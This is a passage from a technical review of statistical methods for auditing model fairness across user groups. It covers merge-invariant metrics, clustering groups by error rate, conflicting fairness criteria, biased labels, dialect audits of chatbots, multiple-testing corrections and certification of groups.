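A model is calibrated if its probabilities match the observed rates, so that 30% of the people to whom it assigns a 30% risk have the outcome. Suppose it assigns a 30% risk to everyone in two equally large groups whose true rates are 40% and 20%. The calibration error is 10 points in each group, but zero when the groups are combined, because the combined true rate is 30%. An algorithm that compared only the sizes of the errors would merge the two groups, and the model would appear perfectly calibrated for the merged group, although it understates the risk for half of these people and overstates it for the rest.

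Keeping the sign of the gap between the average prediction and the true rate solves this problem, because the gap is −10 points in one group and +10 in the other. The signed gap is an average over people, so it is merge-invariant, and the algorithm will keep the two groups separate if they are large enough. Errors can still cancel within a group, for example if the model overestimates the risk of low-risk members and underestimates the risk of high-risk ones, so it is safer to compare people within the same band of predicted risk.

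The Brier score is merge-invariant too, but it measures both calibration and how much outcomes vary within a group. In this example, it is 0.25 for the group with a true rate of 40% and 0.17 for the other. Calibration error contributes 0.1² = 0.01 to each score, and the variation in outcomes contributes the remaining 0.24 and 0.16. The algorithm could therefore separate two groups for which the model is equally badly calibrated.

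### One model, four sets of clusters

Even among metrics that pass, the choice of metric can completely change the clusters. The invented example below has four groups of 4,000 patients and a model that selects patients for a care programme by predicting who will return to hospital. The last row shows the clusters that the merging algorithm would find on each metric with α = 0.05.

| Group | Patients who return | False positive rate | False negative rate | Error rate | Selection rate |
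|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 5% | 20% | 6.5% | 12.5% |
| B | 10% | 5% | 50% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| C | 30% | 5% | 20% | 9.5% | 27.5% |
| D | 30% | 5% | 50% | 18.5% | 18.5% |
| **Clusters** | | ABCD | AC, BD | A, BC, D | A, B, C, D |

The model seems to treat all groups alike when they are compared on false positive rates. Clustering on error rates puts group B with group C, although the model misses half of the patients in B who need the programme and only a fifth of those in C. This difference doesn't show in the error rate because few patients in B return at all. If the aim is to avoid leaving patients who need the programme without a place, the false negative rate is the right metric, and the model serves groups B and D badly. An analyst should choose the metric before seeing the results, since someone who tries all four can pick whichever set of clusters looks best.

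Two of these comparisons correspond to well-known definitions of fairness: demographic parity, which requires equal selection rates, and equalized odds, which requires equal false positive and false negative rates. Sepehri and DiCiccio define equalized odds correctly but then, evidently by mistake, use the same name for equal selection rates. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) give the standard definitions in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*. The mix-up matters in practice because groups B and D satisfy equalized odds, yet the model selects almost twice as large a share of D as of B.

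Equalized odds involves two rates, so to test a pair of groups the analyst computes the usual statistic once for false positive rates and once for false negative rates, then adds the two. The two statistics are independent because they come from different people. If each rate is the same in both groups, the sum therefore follows a chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom instead of one. In the example this gives the clusters AC and BD. The shortcut of testing only neighbours in a sorted list no longer works, because two rates don't give a single order.

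### Why the criteria conflict

Groups A and C have the same false positive and false negative rates, but they differ in precision. The model selects 500 patients in A, of whom 320, or 64%, return to hospital. In C it selects 1,100, of whom 960, or 87%, return. Adjusting the model slightly would not fix this, because when two groups have the same error rates, the one with a larger share of true "yes" cases always has higher precision, unless the model makes no false positives.

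A similar conflict holds for risk scores. Cabrera and colleagues describe a result that two research teams proved at about the same time. It concerns groups with different base rates, the base rate being the share of people who have the outcome. In such groups, a risk score can't in general meet all three of these conditions:

- the score is calibrated in every group;
- people with the outcome have the same average score in every group;
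- people without the outcome have the same average score in every group.

To prove this, let *a* be the average score of people with the outcome, *b* the average score of people without it, and *p* a group's base rate. The group's average score is *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*, and calibration requires this to equal *p*. If *a* and *b* are the same in both groups but *p* differs, the equation *b* + *p*(*a* − *b*) = *p* has to hold for two different values of *p*. That is possible only if *b* = 0 and *a* = 1, so the model must predict every case perfectly.

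The best-known example is COMPAS, which the news organisation ProPublica accused of bias because its error rates differed between Black and white defendants. According to Kallus and Zhou, the company behind COMPAS replied that its scores were calibrated and had similar AUCs in both groups. Both sides could be right about the numbers because they used different metrics.

Groups that form one cluster on calibration will usually form several on error rates if their base rates differ. Pfohl and colleagues show that even the best possible predictor for each group, which is calibrated, generally has error rates that differ between groups. People in a cluster with a high false positive rate therefore bear more of the model's mistakes, but a better model for them may not exist.

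### Wrong labels

All the metrics above except the selection rate compare predictions with recorded outcomes, or labels, and the labels can be wrong. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022) concerns one source of such errors in medicine. If doctors test one group of patients less often than others, and the records count untested patients as healthy, the labels miss more of that group's sick patients.

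Suppose a group has 1,000 people, of whom 200 are sick. The model flags 160 of the sick and 40 of the 800 healthy. With correct labels its false negative rate is 20% and its false positive rate 5%. Now take a second group with the same numbers, in which doctors test only half of the sick. The effect on the metrics depends on how the model handles the 100 sick people without a test:

| Situation | True false positive rate | Recorded false positive rate | True false negative rate | Recorded false negative rate |
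|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels correct | 5% | 5% | 20% | 20% |
| Half of the sick untested; model flags 80 of these 100 | 5% | 13.3% | 20% | 20% |
| Half of the sick untested; model flags none of them | 5% | 4.4% | 60% | 20% |

In the middle row the model is as good as before, but the records count 80 of its correct warnings as false alarms, so the algorithm would wrongly report the group as badly served. The problem in the last row is worse. A model trained on the same faulty records could easily learn to overlook the people whom doctors overlook, and it would then miss 120 of the 200 sick people. But its recorded rates would look almost the same as for the well-tested group, so the algorithm would probably merge the two groups.

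More data of the same kind doesn't help, because it shrinks the standard error around the wrong value and makes the analyst more confident in it. Pfohl and colleagues conclude that nobody can detect such errors from the observed data without knowing how the bias arose. An analyst who suspects undertesting needs outside evidence, such as tests on a random sample of the people whom doctors didn't test.

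### Chatbots and other open-ended systems

When a chatbot helps someone write a letter, there is no recorded right answer to compare its output with. Researchers have found several substitutes for the error rate, and the easiest is to ask questions with known answers. *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos* (2026) did this with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, using versions of the questions that imitate the English of people with other first languages. ChatGPT-5.2 got 85.7% of the original questions right, compared with 73.7% in the version imitating French speakers, 70.6% for German speakers, 70.4% for Japanese speakers and 68.8% for Arabic speakers. Heavy typing errors reduced accuracy to 80.8% on their own and to 64.1% when combined with the Arabic version.

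Another substitute is to have people grade the answers. Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025), in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, tested Rufus, the shopping assistant in Amazon's app. They used software to convert questions that shoppers might ask into five other varieties of English, including African American, Indian and Singaporean English. They also made increasingly informal versions, the last with typos, for 720 prompts in total. They marked by hand whether each answer was incorrect and whether it expressed uncertainty, for instance by asking for clarification.

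Rufus gave incorrect answers significantly more often to prompts in African American, Indian and Singaporean English than to prompts in standard American English. For unsure answers, the gap was significant only for Indian and Singaporean English, so here too the choice of metric affects which groups appear badly served. Much of the problem came from the omission of "is", which is common in African American and Singaporean English. Rufus was wrong for 6 of 108 prompts of the form "Is this jacket machine washable?" For the form "This jacket machine washable?", it was wrong for 25 of 36, because it searched for other products instead of answering. Because software wrote the prompts, the test is evidence of how Rufus handles certain kinds of text, but only indirect evidence of how it serves the people who write that way.

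Grading by hand is slow, so larger studies use a second language model as the judge. *Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026) took writing requests that real users had sent to chatbots in Chinese and used a model to translate them into English at four levels of proficiency in each of five respects, such as vocabulary, organisation and spelling. The study then gave 5,000 of these prompts to 34 open-weight models, and a judge model rated the answers from 1 to 5. Answers scored 0.04 to 0.14 points higher with one extra level of proficiency in a single respect, compared with about 0.21 points higher when the model answering was ten times as large.

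The share of wrong answers and the average rating are both averages over answers, so they are merge-invariant and the clustering algorithm can use them. Researchers often put the same question to the chatbot in every group's version, so a hard question worsens every group's results. The usual test assumes independent samples, so it would overstate the uncertainty of the gaps between groups, and the algorithm would merge too many groups. Harvey and colleagues used paired tests, which compare the answers question by question. The judge can also be wrong. When Zhou and colleagues checked 100 answers, the judge's ratings had a correlation of 0.55 with the average rating of two people. Random errors only add noise, but a judge that gives lower ratings to the style of answers one group tends to receive would distort the clusters just as biased labels do.

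What counts as good service also depends on the system's purpose. Harvey and colleagues note that refusing to give a direct answer is a failure in a shopping assistant but may be what a tutoring chatbot should do. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) found that GPT-4 and a Llama model never refused a request for advice, whatever the user's stated age, gender or nationality, but that the warmth of their answers varied. The groups would all form one cluster if compared on refusals but might form several if compared on warmth.

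Answers can also be compared between groups without judging their quality. *Quantifying Fairness in LLMs Beyond Tokens* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) breaks long answers into separate claims and tests whether answers to different groups are less alike than answers within one group. *Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models in Academic Library Reference Services* (2025) trained classifiers to guess a library user's race or ethnicity from the chatbot's reply. Random guessing among the six categories would be 16.7% accurate, and the only significant result was 18.6%, for Llama 3.1, so the replies hardly differed. Such comparisons can reveal unequal treatment, but they don't produce a score for each group and can't show which group got the worse answers.

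### Whose answers are they?

A chatbot's developer may not know who its users are. Researchers have asked volunteers to report their own groups, or have signalled a group to the model through a name, a short biography or a direct statement such as "I am a woman". *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) compared six such signals on seven models, testing for differences by gender, ethnicity and age in eight sets of questions, or 24 comparisons per signal. It found significant differences in 1 of the 24 when a name appeared in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), in 9 when the model saw a real earlier conversation by a member of the group, and in 20 when the user's own message stated the group directly. The clusters would therefore depend heavily on the signal, and direct statements, which are rare in real use,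 would probably exaggerate the differences.

Inferring people's groups from their conversations works poorly. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) used a strong model, Kimi K2.6, to predict seven attributes of each person from a single conversation. For only two of the seven, gender and English proficiency, did the model do better than always choosing the most common group.

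Neplenbroek and colleagues also measured how much three smaller models' advice differed between groups when a question followed a real conversation. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025), an earlier study of similar conversations, had reported significant differences between some groups on more than half of the questions in certain fields. Neplenbroek and colleagues found that the gaps were small. Where the differences were significant, the two groups furthest apart received different answers to at most 2 of 50 yes-or-no questions. Their recommended salaries differed by $342 on average, whereas the salaries recommended in individual conversations differed by up to $20,000. The topic of the conversation predicted the advice much better than the user's age, gender or ethnicity did. The merging algorithm accepts any recorded attribute, so an analyst can also define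 groups by topic.

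## How well has the merging method been tested?

Sepehri and DiCiccio tested their algorithm on simulated data and on real experiments at LinkedIn, and nobody else appears to have published a test of it. All the data came from real or simulated A/B tests, so the algorithm clustered groups by treatment effect rather than by error rate. A group's treatment effect is the average outcome among its members who got the new version, minus the average among those who kept the old one. Its squared standard error is the sum of the squared standard errors of the two averages.

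### A simulation with a known answer

A simulation can show whether a method finds the groups that truly differ, because the analyst sets the true effects, which are unknown in real data. Sepehri and DiCiccio simulated an experiment in Asian and African countries. Each country had 100 treated users, who got the new version, and 100 control users, who didn't. The treatment effect in the Asian countries differed from that in the African ones, so a good method should group the Asian countries into a cluster. They tried 20 effect sizes and ran the simulation 100 times for each.

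With so few users, data from a single country give only an imprecise estimate of the effect. If individual outcomes had a standard deviation of 1, one country's measured effect would have a standard error of √(1/100 + 1/100), or 0.14, so a true effect of 0.2 would be hard to distinguish from noise. Pooling ten similar countries would reduce the standard error to 0.045, but it is hard to know which countries to pool.

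The rival method in this test was Causal Tree, which Athey and Imbens (2015) designed in *Recursive Partitioning for Heterogeneous Causal Effects* to find groups that respond differently to a treatment. It works from the top down, starting with all users together and considering every way of splitting them by a recorded feature, such as under 40 against 40 and over. It picks the split with the best score, then splits each part again in the same way. A split scores higher when the treatment effect differs more between the parts, and lower when small parts make the estimates noisier. The algorithm then removes splits that don't improve predictions on held-out data. Finally, it estimates the effect in each part from a separate sample not used to choose the splits, which Athey and Imbens call honest estimation.

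The merging algorithm recovered the Asian cluster almost every time once the effect reached 0.2, while Causal Tree still failed to recover it at an effect of 1. The merging algorithm was also about 3,500 times faster, taking 27 milliseconds compared with 95 seconds for Causal Tree.

However, the task suited the merging algorithm. Countries have no natural order, and a tree that receives each country as a separate yes-or-no feature can detach only one country per split. It would need a split for every Asian country and would leave them in many small groups instead of one cluster. If the data had recorded each user's continent, a single split would have been enough. Athey and Imbens built their tree method for data with many attributes per person and no predefined groups. The simulation is good evidence that merging works better on a ready-made list of unordered groups, but it provides little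 evidence about users whom a model fails because of some combination of age, income and location.

Athey and Imbens also designed Causal Tree for a different purpose: to estimate the effect accurately, which doesn't always require finding the true groups. If the effect is tiny, one average for everybody can be closer to the truth than two noisy averages, and the score then favors a tree that doesn't split. That doesn't excuse Causal Tree's failure at an effect five times as large as one the merging algorithm found easily, but it fits the one result that favored Causal Tree. For small effects, Causal Tree estimated the effect up to 15 times more efficiently than the merging algorithm. Statisticians usually measure efficiency by the mean squared error, so a factor of 15 means that the typical error was about a quarter as large.

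Selection probably contributed to this result too. Athey and Imbens give the example of a rule that separates two groups only if their measured difference exceeds some value *c*. The measured difference is right on average over all samples, but it is too large on average in the samples where the rule separates the groups, because chance tended to widen the gap in those samples. The merging algorithm has such a rule. With the cut-off of 10.22 from the six-group example, two clusters stay apart only if the gap between them is at least √10.22, or about 3.2, times its standard error. If the true gap equals one standard error, every gap the algorithm reports is at least three times the true gap.

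The size of a reported gap is therefore less reliable than its existence, especially when the gap only just passed the cut-off. Measuring the clusters again on fresh data removes the exaggeration, as honest estimation does in Causal Tree, but it leaves less data for each step. *Honesty in Causal Forests* (2025) found that honest estimation often made the estimates worse, and *Accuracy Limits of Causal Trees for Individualized Treatment Effects* (2025) examines the theoretical limits on such trees' accuracy. Causal Tree was a natural comparison in 2020, but outperforming it is now weaker evidence for the merging method.

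### Experiments with nothing to find

The real data included 2,218 LinkedIn experiments with no true difference between groups, each divided into 21 subgroups. The right answer for these experiments is always a single cluster, so any run that ends with two or more is a false alarm. Sepehri and DiCiccio found that the false alarm rate was slightly too high at strict thresholds and acceptable at the others they tested.

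A slight excess at a strict threshold is hard to interpret, because so few false alarms are involved:

| Error tolerance | False alarms allowed in 2,218 experiments | Typical chance variation |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 111 | ±10 |
| 1% | 22 | ±5 |
| 0.1% | 2 | ±1.5 |

At a tolerance of 0.1%, one extra false alarm raises the measured rate by almost half of its target, so some of the excess could be luck. But it could also be a real weakness, since the chi-square distribution is only an approximation for real data and is usually least accurate for very small p-values, which the method depends on. With 21 groups and α = 0.05, the threshold α/*K*² is about 0.0001.

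Sepehri and DiCiccio ran a Gaussian mixture model on the same 2,218 experiments, and it reported a difference in 7 of them (0.3%). That is an excellent false alarm rate, but a method that always reported a single cluster would have no false alarms and would be useless. Data without real differences can't show whether a method is well calibrated or rarely reports differences, even real ones. Testing that requires data with differences of known size, and the simulation is the only such test in the paper.

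The last piece of evidence is the LinkedIn experiment, which compared two ways of welcoming new members by email. It shows the method applied to a real product decision, but it can't show that the clusters were correct, because nobody knows the true effect of the email on each group.

### No test on a model before launch

Sepehri and DiCiccio define fairness metrics for use on stored data, but they report no case of clustering user groups by such a metric before a launch. Only the mathematics and an analogy with treatment effects support that use.

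The analogy is reasonable, since the algorithm needs only a number and a standard error for each group. It is weakest for small groups and rare errors. If a model is wrong for 2% of the people in a group and the test set contains 60 of them, the chance that it makes no errors on those 60 is 0.98⁶⁰, or about 30%. Among a thousand such groups, about 300 would have no errors, and the statistical test can't handle a group without errors. The simulated countries had 200 users each, so they didn't test how the method handles groups of unequal size.

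The experiments on real data also had only 21 subgroups, whereas the case for clustering rests on services with more than a thousand. With more groups, the algorithm has more opportunities to separate groups that differ only by chance, so an acceptable false alarm rate with 21 groups does not guarantee an acceptable rate with 1,080. None of the experiments tested whether developers who see clusters make better decisions than developers who see the full table.

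Outsiders could fill some of these gaps fairly easily. Sepehri and DiCiccio did not release their code, but the algorithm is short enough to reimplement from its description, and public datasets that record age, sex and ethnicity would be enough to test it on error rates. No such replication seems to exist, whereas bias-aware clustering, which splits users instead of merging groups, has been used in a published audit of a real system in the Netherlands.

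### What LinkedIn has used since

LinkedIn has published a good deal about how it checks its models for fairness, but none of it describes the merging algorithm. Its open-source LinkedIn Fairness Toolkit (LinkedIn, 2020) computes fairness metrics for training data and models, and can adjust a model's scores. The toolkit compares groups using permutation tests, which DiCiccio helped develop. These tests repeatedly shuffle the group labels among users and count how often the resulting gap between groups is as large as the real one. They work for any performance metric, including those, like AUC, that are not merge-invariant, but the toolkit's documentation does not list a way to combine the results into clusters.

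The company came closest to the idea three years later, in *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn* (Quiñonero-Candela, Jain and colleagues, 2023). The paper examined "People Also Viewed", a feature that recommends other profiles to someone viewing a member's page. The model scored women too low. Among members with the same score, recommendations of women led to more new connections than recommendations of men. To find where the errors were concentrated, the team built a decision tree on the residual, which is the recorded outcome minus the predicted score. The tree split the data so that the residuals of the resulting groups differed most. It could use the model's own features as well as the gender of the people involved.

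This produced a few readable segments with different levels of error, which is also the purpose of merging. The main splits were on the gender of the recommended member and of the member whose page was open, and the cohorts of men generally had lower residuals. The stopping rule was quite different, though. The team limited the tree to three levels, and so to eight cohorts, to keep the result readable, not to meet an error tolerance. Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues cite other work by both Sepehri and DiCiccio but not their clustering paper.

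LinkedIn's current system for measuring fairness by race and ethnicity merges groups by hand. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company applies it to US members, using encrypted data and estimated probabilities of belonging to each of six groups. One test checks whether the lower of two neighbouring candidates in a ranked list turned out to be more relevant, which would suggest that the model had ranked that person too low. Comparing all six groups would require enough data on each of 15 pairs, so the team combined them into two, historically disadvantaged groups and the rest, and found no significant evidence of unjustified ranking.

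Combining groups makes the test more powerful, and because the team based the combinations on history rather than on the results, chance gaps did not affect which groups were merged. However, averaging one badly served group with several well-served ones could hide its poor performance. Clustering by performance would avoid that, but it needs a separate score for each group, and this test produces scores only for pairs.

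For a second system, which recommends items to members, Osoba and colleagues did compute a score for each of the six groups, measuring how well the system ranked relevant items first. They estimated the uncertainty by recomputing the scores on 1,000 random resamples of the data. They counted a difference between two groups as significant only if the groups' confidence intervals did not overlap, and found no significant differences because all the intervals overlapped.

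That rule is stricter than a test at the 5% significance level. For two equally precise scores, 95% intervals separate only when the gap is at least 3.9 times the standard error of either score, which corresponds to a statistic of 7.7 and a p-value of 0.006. Sepehri and DiCiccio's suggested cut-off for six groups, 10.22, is stricter still. Their algorithm could not use these scores directly, because the merging test assumes that the groups' scores are independent. These scores are not independent, since a member with a 70% probability of belonging to one group and a 30% probability of belonging to another counts towards both.

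### Other companies

Other companies have faced the same problem in their A/B tests and published their own solutions. *Scalable heterogeneity detection in online experiments*, from Amazon, justifies its method by saying that existing ones scale poorly in industry, which was also one of Sepehri and DiCiccio's complaints.

Before the LinkedIn paper, Snap, the company behind Snapchat, was using a tool to find countries and other subgroups whose treatment effect differs significantly from the average over all users. *False Discovery Rate Controlled Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Detection for Online Controlled Experiments* (2018) describes the tool, which controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among those it reports. If the rate is 5% and the tool flags 40 countries, about two of them are likely to be false findings.

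Sepehri and DiCiccio did not compare their merging algorithm with Snap's tool, which also starts from ready-made groups and so would have been a closer comparison than Causal Tree. The merging algorithm might well have done better, because Snap's tool compares each group with the average. If half the users live in countries with an effect of 0.2 and half in countries with none, the average is 0.1, so each country differs from the average by only half as much as the two sets of countries differ from each other. Snap's tool would also have returned a list of countries instead of two clusters.

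## When is a difference between clusters more than chance?

Clustering algorithms group similar error rates together, so the clusters look different even when nothing real separates them. If a model serves 100 groups equally well, testing all 4,950 pairs of groups at the 5% level would still produce about 248 false positives.

The standard remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the tolerated chance of a false alarm by the number of tests to get the cut-off for each test. With 4,950 tests, the cut-off is 0.05/4,950, or about 0.00001. The chance of at least one false alarm is then at most 5%, because it can't exceed the sum of the chances for the individual tests. However, a gap has to be 4.4 times its standard error to count as a difference, instead of twice. The correction also assumes that the analyst chose the comparisons before seeing the data, which is impossible with clusters.

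### Testing clusters on the data that formed them

Suppose the same 100 groups are all equal in size and have the same true error rate, and the standard error of one group's measured rate is one unit. An analyst sorts the groups by measured error rate and splits the list in half. By chance alone, the upper half will average about 0.8 units above the true rate and the lower half about 0.8 units below it, a gap of 1.6 units. The usual formula gives this gap a standard error of √(1/50 + 1/50), or 0.2 units, so the gap is 8 times its standard error and the p-value is about 10⁻¹⁵. The formula assumes that the halves were fixed before the measurements, but the analyst used the measurements to choose them.

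The merging algorithm makes a similar cut. In the six-group example, the merge statistics added up to the statistic for a single test of whether all the groups are equal. For *K* groups with equal true rates, this total averages *K* − 1, or 99 for 100 groups. The last merge contributes about 64 of that if the final two clusters are halves, and about 34 if one of them contains only ten groups. The threshold α/*K*² that Sepehri and DiCiccio suggest for reused data corresponds to a cut-off of 20.8. With 100 equal groups, the algorithm would therefore almost always stop too early and report a difference that doesn't exist.

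The threshold works much better with few groups. With six groups, the total averages only 5 and the cut-off is 10.22, so false alarms are rare. With 21 groups of equal size, the statistic for the last merge averages about 13, not far below the cut-off of 14.9. LinkedIn's experiments without real differences used 21 subgroups, which is close to the point where the threshold starts to fail. The effect is weaker when groups differ in size, which may be why the false alarm rate in those experiments was mostly acceptable. Sepehri and DiCiccio justify α/*K*² by analogy with the Bonferroni correction, since the number of pairs is on the order of *K*², but they don't prove that it works.

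A single test of all the groups at once avoids the problem, because it involves no choice of clusters. For 100 groups, the test statistic averages 99 when all the groups are equal, and the cut-off at the 5% level is 123. An analyst can run this test first and start merging only if it finds a difference, which protects against false alarms when all the groups are equal. But if one group is much worse than the rest, the overall test will detect it, and the algorithm may then also split the other 99 groups because of chance differences.

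### What Theorem 2 guarantees

The guarantee behind the method is Theorem 2 in Sepehri and DiCiccio's paper. It uses the threshold α/*K* and has two conditions: the metric must be merge-invariant, and the p-values must be independent of earlier merges. Under these conditions,

- if all the groups are equal, the algorithm reports more than one cluster with probability at most α;
- the probability that it reports a set of clusters as all different, when at least two of them are equal, is also at most α.

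The proof is short:

1. Suppose that two clusters have the same true rate in some round. The algorithm stops only if every pair has a p-value below α/*K*, so it can't stop unless this pair does too.
2. When two true rates are equal, the p-value falls below α/*K* with probability α/*K*. The chance of wrongly stopping in this round is therefore at most α/*K*.
3. Merging *K* groups takes at most *K* − 1 rounds. Adding up the chances over all the rounds gives less than α.

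Merge-invariance keeps equal groups equal after each merge, so the first step applies in every round.

The proof also shows why the algorithm needs no correction for the thousands of pairs within a round. An analyst who tests pairs one at a time raises a false alarm if any equal pair looks different. The algorithm stops only when all the pairs look different, so one equal pair is usually enough to keep it going. Dividing by *K* corrects only for the number of rounds.

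The second step assumes that the clusters were chosen independently of the data used to compare them. If the algorithm used the same data to decide which groups to merge, clusters with no real difference in performance produce small p-values much too often, as the two halves of the sorted list did.

The theorem covers only the clusters' overall rates, so the algorithm can put a group in the wrong cluster without violating the guarantee. For example, a cluster with a true rate of 11% can contain a group whose true rate is 14%, even though another cluster's true rate is 15%.

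### Fresh data for the tests

Sepehri and DiCiccio describe three ways to make the p-values independent of earlier merges. One is to divide the data into *K* parts and use a different part in each round. With many groups, this leaves too little data for each round. If ten million users belong to 1,080 groups, each round would have about 9,300 users, or fewer than nine per group.

Another way is to use new data for each round of testing. Many A/B tests produce results daily, so each round could use one day's results, but merging 1,080 groups into one cluster would then take almost three years. The same members also tend to come back day after day, so the results for different days are not fully independent.

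The most practical way to check whether a difference is more than chance is sample splitting. The analyst divides the users at random into two parts, runs the algorithm on the first part with any threshold, and tests the resulting clusters on the second. With the 100 equal groups, the algorithm would still find false clusters in the first part. But the groups that happened to have high error rates there are no more likely than the others to have high ones in the second part, so the gap between the clusters would shrink to roughly its standard error.

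Splitting the data in half also halves the typical statistic for a real difference, but the second half needs a much weaker correction. The three final clusters in the six-group example form only three pairs, so the Bonferroni cut-off is 0.05/3, which corresponds to a statistic of 5.7. A difference would typically need a statistic of about 11.5 on all the data to reach 5.7 on half of them, which is only slightly more than the α/*K*² cut-off of 10.22. With 1,080 groups and three final clusters, splitting still requires about 11.5, while the α/*K*² cut-off rises to 30. Splitting is also supported by a proof, which α/*K*² lacks.

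The main drawback is that the algorithm forms the clusters from half the data, so it places borderline groups less reliably. A different random split can also give different clusters. An analyst who tries several splits and reports the most striking one is again choosing comparisons after seeing the results.

*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) extends the idea of testing on new data. It tests whether a model reaches a required level of performance in every subgroup above a minimum size. "Anytime-valid" means that the error guarantee holds no matter when the auditor stops collecting data. The test can show that some subgroup falls short without identifying which one, so it doesn't replace clustering.

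### How much of the spread is noise?

Chance also inflates the figures that people use to summarise how unequally a model treats groups. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that, on average over samples,

measured variance between groups = true variance between groups + average squared standard error.

This is because each measured rate is the true rate plus a sampling error, and the variances of independent quantities add up.

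Suppose a model is right for 90% of the users in each of 20 groups, and the test set contains 50 users from each. The true variance between groups is zero, but sampling error alone will give the measured accuracies a standard deviation of about √(0.9 × 0.1/50) = 0.042, or 4.2 percentage points. The best group will typically score about 98% and the worst about 82%. Someone who saw only these two scores would probably conclude that the model was seriously unfair.

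Lum and colleagues tested five other summaries, including the gap between the best and worst groups, which Microsoft's Fairlearn software uses, and an inequality index that LinkedIn's fairness toolkit uses. In simulations, all five overstated the differences. This also makes comparisons between attributes misleading. If 5,000 users have the same true accuracy of 90%, dividing them into 10 equal age groups produces a spread of about 1.3 points, while dividing them into 100 language groups produces one of 4.2 points. The model would appear to discriminate more by language than by age only because there are more language groups. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) points out that ignoring uncertainty can also cause the opposite error, because an audit may miss a real gap in a large group.

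The correction subtracts the average squared standard error from the measured variance and sets a negative result to zero. If the 20 groups had a measured standard deviation of 6 points, the corrected variance would be 36 − 18 = 18, and the estimated true standard deviation would be 4.2 points. The statistician William Cochran introduced this estimator in 1954 for a different purpose.

Putting a confidence interval around the corrected figure is harder. A common method is the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples at random from the existing data and recomputes the result each time. But each new sample adds a second layer of sampling error to the one already in the data, so the analyst has to subtract almost twice as much. Lum and colleagues checked this in simulations with 5,000 people in 100 equal groups. They counted how often a 95% interval contained the true variance:

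| True accuracy in the groups | No correction | One correction | Double correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% in every group | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Evenly spread from 10% to 90% | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |

They then applied the method to the Adult dataset, which contains census records of 48,842 Americans from 1994. Their model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year and was right for 87.3% of the test set. They compared 8 age groups, 5 racial groups and the 40 combinations of the two. Some groups were tiny, such as the oldest age group, which had about 15 people (0.1% of the test set). Without the correction, the true positive rate (the share of high earners that the model identified) seemed to vary significantly by both age and race. With the double correction, the intervals for both included zero, so the true rates could be equal across groups.

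Such a correction is useful before clustering because it estimates how much real variation there is between groups. But it gives one figure for all the groups, so it can't show which ones the model serves badly.

### Certifying groups and flagging them

Cherian and Candès (2024), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, test groups individually and offer two guarantees. An auditor can certify that the model serves certain groups adequately, or flag groups that it serves badly. Both rely on a group's disparity, which is the difference between its metric and a target, usually the average over everyone. Unlike in the merging algorithm, the groups can overlap, so the auditor can examine women, people under 25 and women under 25 in the same audit.

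Certification at the 95% level means there is at most a 5% chance that one or more certificates are false. In each bootstrap sample, the method records the largest change in any group's disparity, after adjusting for group size. It then finds the value that 95% of these largest changes stay below and uses it to set a margin of error for every group. Because the margins allow for the worst case among all the groups, the auditor can look at the results before choosing which groups to discuss.

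In one example, Cherian and Candès tested a method that gives a range for each prediction, meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. They checked 1,275 overlapping intervals of the input variable and found, with 95% confidence, that the ranges contained the true value at least 80.2% of the time in every interval of length 1. Such confidence levels are exact only for large samples. In one simulation with a permitted error of 10%, at least one guarantee was false in 17% of runs with 400 test cases and in 9.5% of runs with 1,600.

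Flagging has a weaker guarantee. Like Snap's tool for A/B tests, it limits only the expected share of false findings, known as the false discovery rate. Cherian and Candès consider this sufficient because a false flag does less harm than a false certificate, which can leave people with a model that works badly for them. A false flag may lead the developers to investigate unnecessarily.

The auditor limits the false discovery rate with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. With *m* groups and a permitted rate *q*, the auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no larger than its position in the list times *q*/*m*. The auditor then flags the group with that p-value and all the groups before it. With 58 groups and *q* = 10%, the first p-value is compared with 0.0017, the tenth with 0.017 and the twenty-ninth with 0.05. The test becomes more lenient for the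 other groups as more groups show strong evidence of a problem.

Cherian and Candès applied this to COMPAS's predictions of reoffending, using data on 6,781 people. They formed 58 subgroups from race, sex, age and their combinations, and looked for groups with a false positive rate more than 5 percentage points above the average. They allowed a false discovery rate of 10%. Earlier work had shown that Black defendants had a high false positive rate. Cherian and Candès traced the problem mainly to younger Black defendants, and also report that the audit flagged nearly every subgroup of people under 25. Many of these subgroups overlap, so the flags are partly repeated evidence about the same people.

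Cherian and Candès got a different result on the same data when they compared precision, the share of people labelled high-risk who did reoffend. They found with 90% confidence that precision was at least 1.87 points higher for Black defendants than for white ones.

Both guarantees assume that the auditor didn't use the test data to find the groups. If an algorithm finds the groups, Cherian and Candès recommend sample splitting, which uses one part of the data to find groups and the other to flag them. An analyst can do the same with clusters from the merging algorithm.

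### Replacing the bootstrap

The bootstrap is slow on large datasets, and its intervals can be too narrow. Tang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing*, replace it with a direct calculation. To test whether a group's true disparity could be 5 points, the method gives each test case a weight so that the weighted disparity is exactly 5 points, while keeping the weights as nearly equal as possible. The more unequal the weights have to be, the less plausible a disparity of 5 points is. The test statistic is

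−2 Σ log(*n* *pᵢ*),

where *n* is the number of cases and *pᵢ* is the weight of case *i*. It is zero if every weight is 1/*n*. If the true disparity is 5 points and the sample is large, the statistic follows a chi-square distribution, so no resampling is necessary. A simplified version measures the inequality of the weights by squared differences, which makes it much faster.

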